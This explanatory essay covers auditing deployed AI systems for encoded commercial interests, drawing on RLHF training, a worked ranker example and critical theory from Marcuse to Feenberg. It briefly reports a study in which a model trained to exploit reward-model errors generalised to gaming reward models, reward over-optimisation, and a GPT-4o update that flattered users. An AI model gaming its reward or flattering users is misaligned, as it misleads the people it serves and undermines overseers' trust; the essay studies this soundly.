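# Auditing the objectives of deployed AI systems for the commercial and other interests they encode

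## What a deployed AI system optimises, and where an interest can enter

An AI system's objective is whatever its makers built, trained or instructed it to achieve. A shopping site's ranking system is built to put products in the order expected to sell best or please customers most, and a chatbot is trained to give the kind of answer that people have rated highly. The people who choose an objective have their own interests, including profit. An objective encodes an interest when it favours one party's gain, whether or not anyone intended it to. Auditing objectives means finding these interests and showing where in the system they occur.

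That work would be easier if each system had one objective in one place. A deployed system has several, set by different people at different times, and they can disagree. Two kinds of company matter most here: the developer, which trains a model and often also serves it to the public, and the operator, a business that puts the model into its own product. Between them they settle five layers:

1. the written aim, a document that describes how the system should behave;
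2. the training signal, a number that training pushes the system to increase;
3. the learned objective, which is what the model in fact came to pursue;
4. the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user usually cannot see;
5. the product metrics, by which a company decides which version to release.

Ranking and pricing systems have no system prompt, but the rules and weights that someone sets by hand on top of the trained part serve much the same purpose.

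### The written aim

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are well-known statements of how a developer wants its models to behave. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn text predictors into assistants, counts such documents among the few tools for comparing a model's behaviour with its designers' intentions. He adds that a major unknown is how hard a developer works to make the model follow the document. A company with a mediocre document may work much harder at this than one with an excellent document.

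An interest can enter here through a clause that looks routine. Suppose a government admits a chatbot to its market only if the developer adds to the document a line that treats a disputed border as settled. Every later stage that relies on the document then reflects the government's preference, but a reader who doesn't know about the dispute will take the line for a note on place names.

### The training signal

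Most chatbots learn their manner through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's preferences between answers into a score and trains the model to raise that score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, this way.

An AI assistant starts as a model that has only learned to continue text. Lambert gives an example from a raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. Three steps turn such a model into an assistant.

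In the first step, OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r, that stands for how much a contractor would like the answer. The link between the numbers and the rankings is a formula for pairs:

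probability that a contractor prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that contractors are equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores a point higher, it predicts that they will prefer that answer about 73% of the time, and if the lead is two points, about 88%. Training fits these probabilities to the rankings by minimising the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

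No person judges anything in the third step. The chatbot answers prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is now the reward, the number that training pushes up. The quantity that the algorithm maximises, averaged over prompts and answers, is

r(prompt, answer) − β · log [ π_new(answer | prompt) / π_old(answer | prompt) ]

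Here π_new is the probability that the current chatbot gives that answer, and π_old is the probability that it would have done so before this step. The second term penalises drift from the earlier model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The released version also mixed in some ordinary text prediction to keep general skills from decaying. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

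Neither formula contains a term for profit or reputation. Interests enter through r, which depends on who did the ranking, under what instructions and on which prompts. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company picked these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that a customer may want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want.

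A single instruction to contractors could make the owner's reputation part of the reward, even if the published aim never mentioned it. If a labelling guide told them to mark down answers that "speculate" about the owner's lawsuits, for example, the reward model would learn to score candid answers about the owner lower, and the chatbot would learn to avoid giving them. The layers can also differ without any such motive. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user while gathering training data, but asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

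Since 2022, developers have moved to training leading models in many rounds, as Lambert describes, and part of the reward now comes from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. These checks leave little room for a commercial preference, except in the choice of tasks. There is more room in the preference stage, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of subtle likings that are hard to quantify. Developers also combine several rewards. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer among its considerations, and explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A developer could therefore encode an interest by changing the weight given to one reward.

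### What the model learned

The reward determines which answers score well, but not what the model learns from them, because different tendencies can produce the same answers during training. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) demonstrates this. Researchers trained a model on documents about 52 invented errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors outside the 47, which is good evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models favour. Because the researchers planted this objective, the experiment shows that a gap between intended and learned objectives is possible, but not how often one arises by accident.

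Milder gaps between what a system optimises and what people want are common. The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what people want, and optimising a proxy hard tends to make it a worse guide. Lambert writes that the reward usually keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines, as the model turns to long, confident answers that score well but help no more than shorter ones. He considers this unavoidable in RLHF because the reward model is only a learned approximation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) warns that high marks from the same workforce that rated the training data show that the model has fitted the ratings, but not whether the ratings capture what people care about.

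An interest can enter at this layer without anyone choosing it. For example, a retailer might train its shopping assistant on customer ratings collected at the checkout. Only people who bought something leave a rating, so nearly all the high ratings go to conversations that ended in a sale, and the model may learn to steer people towards buying.

### The system prompt and the choice of version

A system prompt changes a model's behaviour within hours, without retraining. In April 2025, OpenAI used one as a stopgap while it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. A travel agency could just as quickly add a sentence telling the model to mention partner hotels first, and earn commission from it the same day, without changing the weights, the training data or the published aim. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a behaviour comes from training or from settings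 like the system prompt. Lambert notes that when early chat models refused harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer, people blamed the training, although such settings also contributed.

The last step is deciding what to release. OpenAI says it runs automated evaluations, safety tests and hands-on trials by staff, then a small A/B test in which some users get the new version and the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. This kind of selection is also a form of optimisation, though a slower one. If two candidate versions do equally well on quality but one keeps people chatting four minutes longer, a company that ships the longer-chatting version, and makes the same choice at the next several updates, ends up with a model selected for long conversations,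 even though conversation length was never in the reward. How far this happens in practice is not publicly known. Lambert makes a related complaint about character training, which shapes a model's personality. He says its effects are largely unstudied in public, and he thinks researchers should study them to learn how companies change models to maximise engagement.

### A ranker with two items

The effect of a weight is easiest to see in a system small enough to work out by hand. Let a shop's ranker give each item the score

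score = user value + λ × margin

where user value is the ranker's estimate of how well the item suits the customer, margin is what the shop earns on it in dollars, and λ (lambda) is a number that someone at the shop picks. Item A has a value of 0.80 and a margin of 1. Item B has a value of 0.70 and a margin of 4.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
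| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.78 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | B |

The two scores are equal when 0.80 + λ = 0.70 + 4λ, which gives λ = 0.10 / 3, or about 0.033. Above that value, B ranks first. At λ = 0.05, a dollar of margin counts as much as 0.05 of user value, so B's three extra dollars count as much as 0.15. That is enough to outweigh B's shortfall of 0.10 in user value, but A would still rank first if the shortfall were 0.20.

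At λ = 0.02 the objective already includes the shop's interest, but this does not change the ranking of these two items. At 0.05 there is a conflict of interest, meaning that the choice that is better for the developer, operator or sponsor is worse for the user. A small λ therefore affects the ranking only when items are close in value to the customer, which is when customers are least likely to notice. The customer sees only the ranking, and cannot tell from it whether B came first because of a margin term or an unintentional overestimate of B's value. Inside the company, λ may be one line among hundreds of settings and look like any other engineering choice. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg uses the term "technical code" for a social interest fixed in a technical standard in this way.

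### What an audit of objectives is

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific requirements, carried out to identify risks and improve transparency. An audit of objectives investigates, layer by layer, what a system's makers built, trained or instructed it to achieve, and whose gain that favours. Anthropic uses "alignment audit" more narrowly, to mean a systematic search for hidden objectives that a model is pursuing. Such a search would not cover a commission rule that a company wrote into its own code, which is a central case for an audit of encoded interests.

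An accuracy audit of the two-item ranker would check whether 0.80 and 0.70 are good predictions of buyers' satisfaction, and a harm audit would check whether people who buy B lose money or get hurt. With λ at 0.05, the shop could pass both audits even though the ranker still includes the margin term, because the predictions may be right and B may be a decent product. Conversely, a ranker with λ at zero can do damage through bad estimates, and no one's interest explains that damage.

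Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. They argue that the main risks in conventional machine learning lie in a model's outputs, while in reinforcement learning they come from how designers specify the task at the start. They ask whether political instability comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos on Facebook or from the company's decision to optimise a socially undesirable metric. Their contrast is too sharp, since whoever trains an ordinary classifier also chooses a target for it. Their question about Facebook is still valid, and auditors cannot answer it by counting harmful videos.

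How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the system. Casper and colleagues distinguish four main kinds of access, and the last column of the table relates them to the five layers.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Behaviour, with all the layers mixed together |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | Behaviour in finer detail |
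| White-box | Weights, internal activations and the ability to train the model further | The learned objective |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | The written aim, the training signal, the system prompt and the product metrics |

For companies that fear leaks, they also propose "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights.

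*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access differently, including source code and the training procedure but typically not the training data. Some looser definitions include anything beyond inputs and outputs, whether weights, code or data. These differences matter in a case like the shop's because λ is in the source code. An auditor with white-box access as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defines it could read λ directly, while one with white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it would have the trained model but might never see the line of code that adds the margin. Casper and colleagues conclude that people need to know what access an auditor had to interpret the audit's result properly.

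## How critical theory reads technical design

An auditor who finds λ in a shop's source code knows that margin counts towards the ranking, but not why the shop's engineers may see that line as an ordinary setting rather than a decision in the shop's favour. Critical theory, a tradition of social philosophy that began at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt between the world wars, offers an explanation. Its members, known as the Frankfurt School, extended Marx's criticism of the economy to culture and reason. Herbert Marcuse, Jürgen Habermas and Marcuse's student Andrew Feenberg disagreed about whether technology carries the interests of the people in power.

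### Marcuse's claim and Habermas's reply

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) starts with physics. In his account, modern science describes nature in quantities and leaves out purposes, which separates what is true from what is good. Values then become matters of preference that do not govern how people run things. Nature, with no purposes of its own, becomes material to control, and Marcuse argues that people saw it this way before they designed any particular machine. He calls this a "technological a priori", an assumption that people bring to experience rather than learn from it. Industrial society, he says, treats workers the same way, as units of labour power that managers can count in hours.

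Marcuse considers the objection that a computer can serve a capitalist administration as well as a socialist one. He answers that technology's indifference to ends makes it useful to whoever already sets them. Domination, he writes, extends itself "not only through technology but as technology". Once technology organises all production, a worker who keeps up with a machine seems only to be meeting a technical requirement, not obeying anyone.

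He concludes that science in a peaceful society would form different concepts of nature and "establish essentially different facts". But he denies wanting to return to a physics of qualities, and grants that the existing scientific method is currently the only one with a claim to validity. These statements are hard to reconcile, and he gives no example of a fact that the new science would establish.

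Habermas replied to Marcuse in 1968 with "Technology and Science as Ideology", an essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. It separates two kinds of action. Work, or purposive-rational action, is choosing effective means to an end, and it is judged by whether those means succeed. In interaction, or communicative action, people reach an understanding under shared norms, and the test is whether they agree. Habermas places technology on the side of work. He argues that it extends what hands, legs, senses and brains already do, so it is a project of the whole human species rather than of one class or period. As long as people must work to live, he sees no alternative technology to replace it. Marcuse had hoped people might treat nature as a partner, but Habermas thinks partnership belongs to communicative action.

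Habermas still found an ideology in technology, but he located it in politics. A government that sees its task as keeping the economy running turns public questions into problems for experts, and people stop discussing how they want to live. His remedy is public debate about ends, and it leaves engineers' methods alone. Agger (1976), in *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science*, argues that this position implies a political reformism foreign to Marx, and that Marcuse stayed closer to Marx's thinking.

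The two views lead to different audits of the shop's ranker. A follower of Habermas would accept the sorting algorithm and ask who had a say in setting λ. A follower of Marcuse would object even at λ = 0, because the shop has already turned people's needs into a score to maximise.

### Feenberg and the technical code

In *Marcuse or Habermas*, Feenberg (1996) finds much of Habermas's argument persuasive but thinks it concedes too much to the idea of an autonomous technology. If technology is nothing but effective means, critics can object to how people use a design but not to the design itself. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), *Transforming Technology* (2002) and an earlier essay, Feenberg looks for interests in particular designs, an approach that doesn't need Marcuse's new science.

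That essay, *Subversive Rationalization* (Feenberg, 1992), relies on the observation that a technical problem usually has several workable solutions. Feenberg borrows the example of the bicycle from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Early bicycles with a high front wheel were fast but unstable, and suited sportsmen. Models with two equal wheels were safer and suited people who wanted transport. The two types shared the market for years, and neither was a stage in the development of the other. After the safer type won and received all the later improvements, the high-wheeler came to look like a clumsy first attempt.

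Feenberg's "technical code" is the set of standards through which a social choice of this kind enters a design. His main example is the steamboat boiler, the first technology that the United States government regulated for safety. The steps by which a contested interest became a neutral-looking specification were roughly these:

1. People with different interests disagreed. Hundreds of explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, the year of the first proposal for regulation, and 1852, when regulation began. Shipowners protested at the cost of safer boilers, and they read the growing number of passengers as a vote of confidence. Politicians, meanwhile, won votes by demanding safety.
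2. Engineering could not settle the disagreement. Cheap and expensive boilers both drove boats, and the choice between them depended on how much risk to passengers was acceptable.
3. One side won, and its victory took the form of measurements. Congress required technical improvements, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers eventually issued uniform codes. A judgement about the value of passengers' lives became the thickness of a wall and the design of a valve.
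4. The cost disappeared from the accounts. Nobody listed the thicker wall as the price of safety, and an owner who saved money on it was now committing a crime.
5. Later engineers built on the result. They looked for savings in the parts of the design that were still open, and treated the code as what Feenberg calls "a fixed input".

An engineer who arrives at the fifth step isn't concealing anything. She learned the wall thickness as a fact about proper boilers, and the argument over it ended before she was born. A new employee at the shop could learn λ = 0.05 in the same way.

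The boiler code favoured passengers over owners, so a technical code can protect the weaker party. Feenberg's example of the opposite is the assembly line, which sets the pace of work and reduces the skill it needs. It raises productivity by increasing control over workers, which foremen used to exercise through supervision. Feenberg argues that it counts as progress only where managers have to impose discipline from above, and that a workers' cooperative would look for other ways to produce more.

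Feenberg also uses child labour to argue that claims of technical necessity often hold only for the current design. Factory owners and economists in nineteenth-century England said that industry required children and a long working day. One member of parliament called regulation "a false principle of humanity". After the reformers won, factories intensified the work of adults, children went to school, and later machines depended on the skill and discipline learned there. The inference is sound for boilers and child labour, but Feenberg chose two cases in which the reformers won and the costs faded, so they can't show how often warnings about costs turn out to be right.

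### Formal and substantive bias

Feenberg calls the familiar kind of bias, unequal treatment, substantive bias. An employer who throws away applications with foreign names is an example. A system has formal bias when every part works properly and applies the same rule to everyone, but the choice and arrangement of the parts favour one side. Feenberg models this idea on Marx's account of wages. The employer pays the market price for a day's labour, which is fair by the rules of exchange. But the employer owns the factory and the workers have only their labour to sell, so in Marx's view the fair exchange keeps enriching the employer.

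According to *Mediation is Message*, a later essay by Feenberg, the Frankfurt School set out to analyse bias in rational systems but never developed the categories to do it. *The Rational Critique of Rationality* identifies these systems as markets, organisations and technologies, which work by equal exchange, formal rules and calculated optimisation. Each can meet its own standard of correctness and still favour someone. For example, the designers of nineteenth-century factory machines made assumptions about the age of the workforce. A machine built to a child's height may run perfectly, but its designers assumed that a child would operate it.

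A ranker that deducts points from a named rival's products has a substantive bias, and an auditor can point to the rule. If a retailer trains a shopping assistant on ratings collected at the checkout, the bias is formal. The ratings are sincere and the training treats them all alike, but collecting them at the checkout favours answers that end in a sale. The shop's λ is also formal in Feenberg's sense, because one formula covers every product and customer, although here the favoured interest has its own term. An auditor who looks only for unfair rules would miss the checkout case. To find it, the auditor has to ask where else the retailer could have collected ratings and who would have gained.

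Feenberg's instrumentalization theory describes how such choices enter a device. In *Modernity Theory and Technology Studies*, Feenberg uses it to connect theories of modern society as the spread of calculation and control with studies of how particular technologies developed. Primary instrumentalization takes a thing out of its surroundings and reduces it to its useful properties. Secondary instrumentalization fits it into a device and a way of life, with their laws, tastes and users. For example, felling a tree and sawing it into lumber is primary, and fitting the lumber into a house according to building codes and the owners' taste is secondary. Feenberg warns against reading these as successive stages, because codes and taste already influence which trees loggers cut and to what size.

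The ratings that train a chatbot have the same two sides. A rating takes an answer out of its conversation and records only that a contractor preferred it to another answer. The labelling guide, the choice of contractors and the product the model will be used in determine what this preference means.

### Immanent critique and critical technical practice

Critical theorists use immanent critique, a method that goes back to Hegel and Marx, to judge an institution by the standards it claims for itself rather than by their own values. Marcuse uses it when he writes that the industrial apparatus defeats its own purpose if that purpose is a humane existence.

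Suppose the shop promises on its help page to show "the products that suit you best". The critic works out that this promise requires A to rank above B, then checks the actual ranking and finds B on top. Checking an advertisement works the same way, but the critic also asks whether the shop depends on the gap between promise and practice. If keeping the promise would cost the shop a large part of its income, the gap is not an oversight, and a complaint to the help desk is unlikely to close it. A critic can use a developer's published specification as the standard in the same way.

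The method can expose a gap, but it doesn't show that a better design would work. Philip Agre, who trained as an AI researcher at MIT in the 1980s, tried to combine criticism with building. In "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" (1997), he describes how researchers in his field took ordinary words such as "plan", defined them formally, and then saw all human activity as making and carrying out plans. When they ran into trouble, they built more elaborate planners because they had no other vocabulary for describing the trouble.

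Agre's procedure is to find a field's central metaphor, notice what that metaphor marginalizes, and build a system around it. He and David Chapman wrote a program that played a video game by responding to its immediate situation, without a plan of the usual kind. Agre wanted the difficulties of building a system to reveal assumptions that its builders didn't know they had, whereas value-sensitive design builds chosen values into a system from the start.

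This suggests auditing a system's objectives by building the alternative its designers rejected. If an auditor trains a second shopping assistant on ratings from all visitors and it works about as well, the retailer can no longer say that it had to collect ratings only at the checkout. If the second assistant fails, the retailer's defence is stronger.

### The profit motive in AI alignment

Several papers from 2026 apply this tradition, or arguments close to it, to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for the theory of value in alignment research. They began with four influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT, collected 576 works that cite them, and kept 94 that treat values as central. They read these themselves and scored them on questions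 such as whether a paper defines values and whether it treats them as measurable. They had assumed that papers on value alignment would discuss human values, and added the question about definitions after a first reading showed that few did.

Most of the 94 papers don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Smart and colleagues trace this substitution to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices reveal what they value. They also note that many researchers default to "helpful, honest and harmless", a list Anthropic published in 2021, because it comes with the available datasets and benchmarks. This resembles the last step in the boiler case, where a choice that someone once had to argue for becomes an input. Smart and colleagues warn that developers who replace human raters with LLM judges, language models that score other models' outputs,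 may close off other ways of contesting a system's values.

On the profit motive, they cite Dai's criticism that financial incentives often turn alignment work into product development in disguise. They add that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to open up its archives because the company claimed that its method produces value-aligned systems, a claim no independent body had evaluated. If that account is right, "aligned" is already a selling point. But the scoring of the 94 papers covers how researchers think about values and doesn't test whether profit changed any result. A test would need cases where the better answer for the user earns the company less, and a record of which answer the company called aligned.

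*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) reaches a similar question from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one party delegates a task to another that may have different aims or better information. LaCroix describes misalignment along three axes: whether the formal objective captures what the principal wants, whether the principal can observe and verify what the system does, and which people count as principals. A system can do well on the first two and still serve developers and companies to the detriment of the people it affects. If the shop owner chose λ = 0.05 deliberately and can check its effects, the ranker is aligned with the owner but not with the customer who would have been better off with A. LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs, and treats this as a question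 of governance.

*Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues, 2026) cites Marcuse and Feenberg by name. The researchers held design sessions with 27 freelancers in 2024 and continued with them for three months on Slack. They argue that current tools favour individual speed over collaboration, and they see this as an example of Marcuse's technological rationality. The freelancers wanted "auxiliary" AI that people direct, and feared tools that reuse their work without attribution. These responses are useful evidence of what one group of users lacks, but weaker evidence for Marcuse's theory, because the researchers designed the sessions to make participants question the dominant logic of AI and asked them to criticise the present before imagining alternatives. The study also gathered no evidence on why companies built the tools as they did.

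### Whether any design could pass

A theory that finds domination in every design can't distinguish harmful designs from harmless ones. *Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024) comes close to having this problem. Kronlund-Drouault considers it obvious that AI companies, as capitalist corporations, would align their models with their class interests, and proposes that most large models express what Marxists call the dominant ideology. Apparent neutrality then counts as a sign of that ideology. Models from the French company Mistral supposedly lean slightly to the left of American ones, but a footnote explains that they still fall within the dominant ideology.

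The paper's experiments don't help decide the matter. In one, training the small model GPT-2 on Trotskyist texts reduced the distance between its internal representations of "fascism" and "capitalism" from 2,199 to 385. Kronlund-Drouault calls the word pairs cherry-picked. Even at face value, the result shows that training on political texts can change a model's political associations, but it isn't evidence of what commercial developers do.

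Feenberg's version is less open to this criticism because a claim about a technical code can turn out false. Such a claim requires a rival design that would have worked, a choice between the designs, and parties who stood to gain or lose from it. If only one boiler design could have driven a steamboat, that design doesn't reflect a technical code. Feenberg is less careful about the assembly line. He says how people in a cooperative economy would view it but offers no such economy as evidence. He also sets aside the most obvious comparison, communist industry, by arguing that it shared the same rationality, since it too was managed from above.

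### The bridges on Long Island

Critics can go wrong even when they have facts to cite, as a famous case shows. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner reported that Robert Moses, the official who built New York's parks and roads, made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses. This would have made it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who often depended on buses, to reach the public beach at Jones Beach. Winner drew on Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

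The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story in "Do Politics Have Artefacts?" (1999). The rules for parkways already excluded buses and other commercial traffic, parkways elsewhere also had low bridges, and other roads led to the beach. Joerges concluded that the story had survived as a parable, and that the political force of built things depends on the rules and interpretations people attach to them.

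His objection affects the claims about both Moses's intention and the bridges' effect. The claim about intention rests largely on what a former colleague told Caro, and low bridges on other parkways make an innocent explanation more plausible. The effect is doubtful because higher bridges would have let no more buses through while the ban was in force. Similarly, the shop's ranker includes the margin term at λ = 0.02, but the term does not move A from first place.

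One reply to Joerges comes from the same colleague, who explained that a law is easier to change than a bridge. On that account, the bridges were insurance against a repeal of the ban. Winner also gave other examples, including a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It favoured large growers who could afford it and put many small growers out of business, but Winner didn't claim that anyone had planned this. The harvester is a better model than the bridges for most audits of AI systems, because the case doesn't depend on anyone's secret intentions.

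### A field without a method

In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), themselves members of the field, argue that critical AI studies has borrowed its methods from older disciplines and has none suited to its object. Critics often type in a prompt, receive a bad answer and present it as evidence about the whole system, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. Critics of image generators emphasized hands with too many fingers, and could no longer use them as evidence once developers fixed the fault.

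Two further habits make this worse. Critics who call a model a black box assume that they can study only its inputs and outputs, and produce folk theories with little connection to how the system works. They also tend to assume that one fixed algorithm produces what they see, although companies constantly run A/B tests and the next user may get a different version. Offert and Dhaliwal want criticism to take probability seriously and still include close qualitative reading, but they don't want the humanities to copy technical benchmarks.

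Their complaint applies to claims about encoded interests. If a travel chatbot recommends a partner hotel once, the cause may be a commission clause in the system prompt, a tendency learned in training, or chance. Repeating the question a thousand times can rule out chance, but it can't show which of the other two is the cause.

Most of this does not apply to Feenberg's historical cases, which rest on accident counts, laws and rival designs rather than single outputs. Smart and colleagues got partway to a method by asking the same questions of every paper. Their result still depends on their judgement, because the same team chose the papers, wrote the questions and did the scoring.

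### Where the critic stands

Critics of an ideology belong to the society that holds it, so it may shape their own thinking. According to course material from Lancaster University, Marx criticised the dominant ideology from a position outside it, which for him was science. Marcuse couldn't do the same, because science was part of what he criticised. He accepted that his analysis needed a position outside the existing system, but also that it had to rest on what that society was already capable of. AI research has a similar problem. For example, several of the researchers who wrote the study of 94 alignment papers work for Google, which sells AI models and publishes alignment research.

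Immanent critique avoids part of the difficulty, since it judges a thing by that thing's own standard. An employee of the shop can compare its promise with its ranking as well as anyone else can, and others can repeat the comparison. Feenberg answers that a critic only has to stand outside the group that a design already serves, which is much easier than standing outside society. Steamboat passengers, for example, could object to exploding boilers without a theory of capitalism. He adds that people whom the designers left out voice their interests politically, and that insiders hear these demands as mere ideology because the existing design already represents the insiders' own interests.

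Feenberg's answer also applies when the shop states openly that it ranks products partly by margin. Immanent critique can't help there, because the shop's practice doesn't contradict its claim. The objection then has to come from the customers who were shown B first, or from someone acting for them.

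## What would show that an objective favours an interest

A customer who sees B at the top of the shop's list may complain that the shop put its margin ahead of her needs. This is a causal claim, and it is true only if the shop would have ranked A first if B had earned it no more than A did. An auditor with access to the ranker can check this by cutting B's margin from 4 to 1. At λ = 0.05, B then scores 0.75 against A's 0.85, so A moves to the top and the customer is right. Most systems are harder to check, and at least one philosopher denies that a design can contain anyone's values.

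### Whether a design can contain values

People who think technology is value-neutral hold that only its uses are good or bad. To them, a knife is just a tool, whether someone peels an orange or commits a murder with it. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, calls this view a platitude among the public and technology developers, although most philosophers of technology reject it. Heyndels names Joseph Pitt, who defended the view at length in 2014, as a clear exception.

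In Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that if artefacts contain values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to find those values by examining the artefacts, and that they can't. Pitt imagines a plan of one of Robert Moses's overpasses on Long Island that gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed. He sees no principled reason to call one number a human value and the other a measurement. Looking at the finished bridge, he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. For Pitt, a value is an endorsement that moves people to act, so it belongs to people, and he could likewise deny that λ contains one.

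Miller replies that values can be present but hard to see. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by never notice. Investigators can still identify such values, for example from design documents. Miller proposes a sufficient condition: an artefact embodies a value if it has features that it needs to perform a value-laden function and that nothing else reasonably justifies. If part of a phone's chip were useful only for smoothing wrinkles in selfies, the chip would embody an ideal of beauty. The shop's margin term meets this condition fairly easily. Ratings collected at the checkout may not, because a retailer can say that the checkout is the cheapest place to collect them.

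Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, give a different answer from Pitt's. They use the example of sea dikes, whose function of protecting against floods is hard to separate from the value of safety. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and, because of that design, using it properly promotes the value. This distinguishes three kinds of value that critics often confuse. The intended value is what the designers aimed at, the embodied value is what the design promotes in proper use, and the realised value is what happens in practice. The designers of a faulty pacemaker intended to improve patients' well-being, but the device doesn't embody that value. For an auditor, a memo about raising profits is evidence of an intended value and a rise in profits is evidence of a realised one, but neither alone shows that the design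 favours profit.

The requirement of intention is a problem for audits. By the definition above, a recommender system that keeps showing people opinions they already hold embodies no bad value if nobody planned this. A defender of the definition can answer that designers have a duty to correct such an effect once they learn of it, but until then an assistant that favours sales without anyone having intended it would pass the audit. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that relying on designers' intentions makes embedded values hard to know and leaves no room for them to change. Klenk proposes using affordances instead, which are the actions that an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances.

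An auditor can measure likelihoods without knowing what the designers were thinking, so the dispute with Pitt matters less than it first appears. Pitt can hold that only people have values and still accept that raising λ changes which product customers see first.

### Kinds of bias, and designing for values

Measuring an effect is easier for an auditor who knows where it might come from. In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguish three kinds of bias by origin:

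- Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who commission and design the system. A shop owner who wants to hold back a rival's products brings this kind.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from turning a human matter into something a computer can process. If two products tie and the software breaks ties alphabetically, Acme gains over Zenith.
- Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or their society differ from what the designers expected. A ranker built for hobbyists may serve beginners badly once they arrive.

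"Bias in Computer Systems" gives the example of the two main reservation systems that US travel agents used in the 1980s, which American Airlines and United owned. The systems ranked trips with a single airline above trips that involved a change of airline. Foreign airlines generally could not fly domestic American routes, so when a traveller needed a domestic connection, those airlines' flights appeared further down the list, often past the first screen. If the owners chose the rule to hurt competitors, the bias was what the paper calls preexisting. The small screen made it worse, which is a technical cause. The list of flights would be the same under either explanation, so an auditor would need the owners' records to choose between them.

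Friedman also helped to develop value-sensitive design, a method for building chosen values into technology. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* traces the method to the rapid computerisation of the 1990s and describes the conceptual, empirical and technical phases that designers repeat. An auditor can apply the same phases to a finished system.

In the conceptual phase, the auditor of the shop's ranker lists everyone it affects, including the maker of A, who may never visit the site but loses sales when B ranks first, and decides what counts as serving each of them. The empirical phase tests these ideas on real people, perhaps by asking buyers a month later whether they would choose the same product again. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) mentions stakeholder analysis and consultation with citizens as key methods. In the technical phase,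 the auditor looks for the parts of the system that help or hinder the values identified in the conceptual phase, and finds λ.

An auditor should define "serving customers" before seeing a shop's rankings, because afterwards it is easy to pick a definition that the shop passes or fails. Value-sensitive design doesn't settle what to do when the listed stakeholders want incompatible things, and a company that runs the process itself can decide who is listed.

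### The counterfactual test

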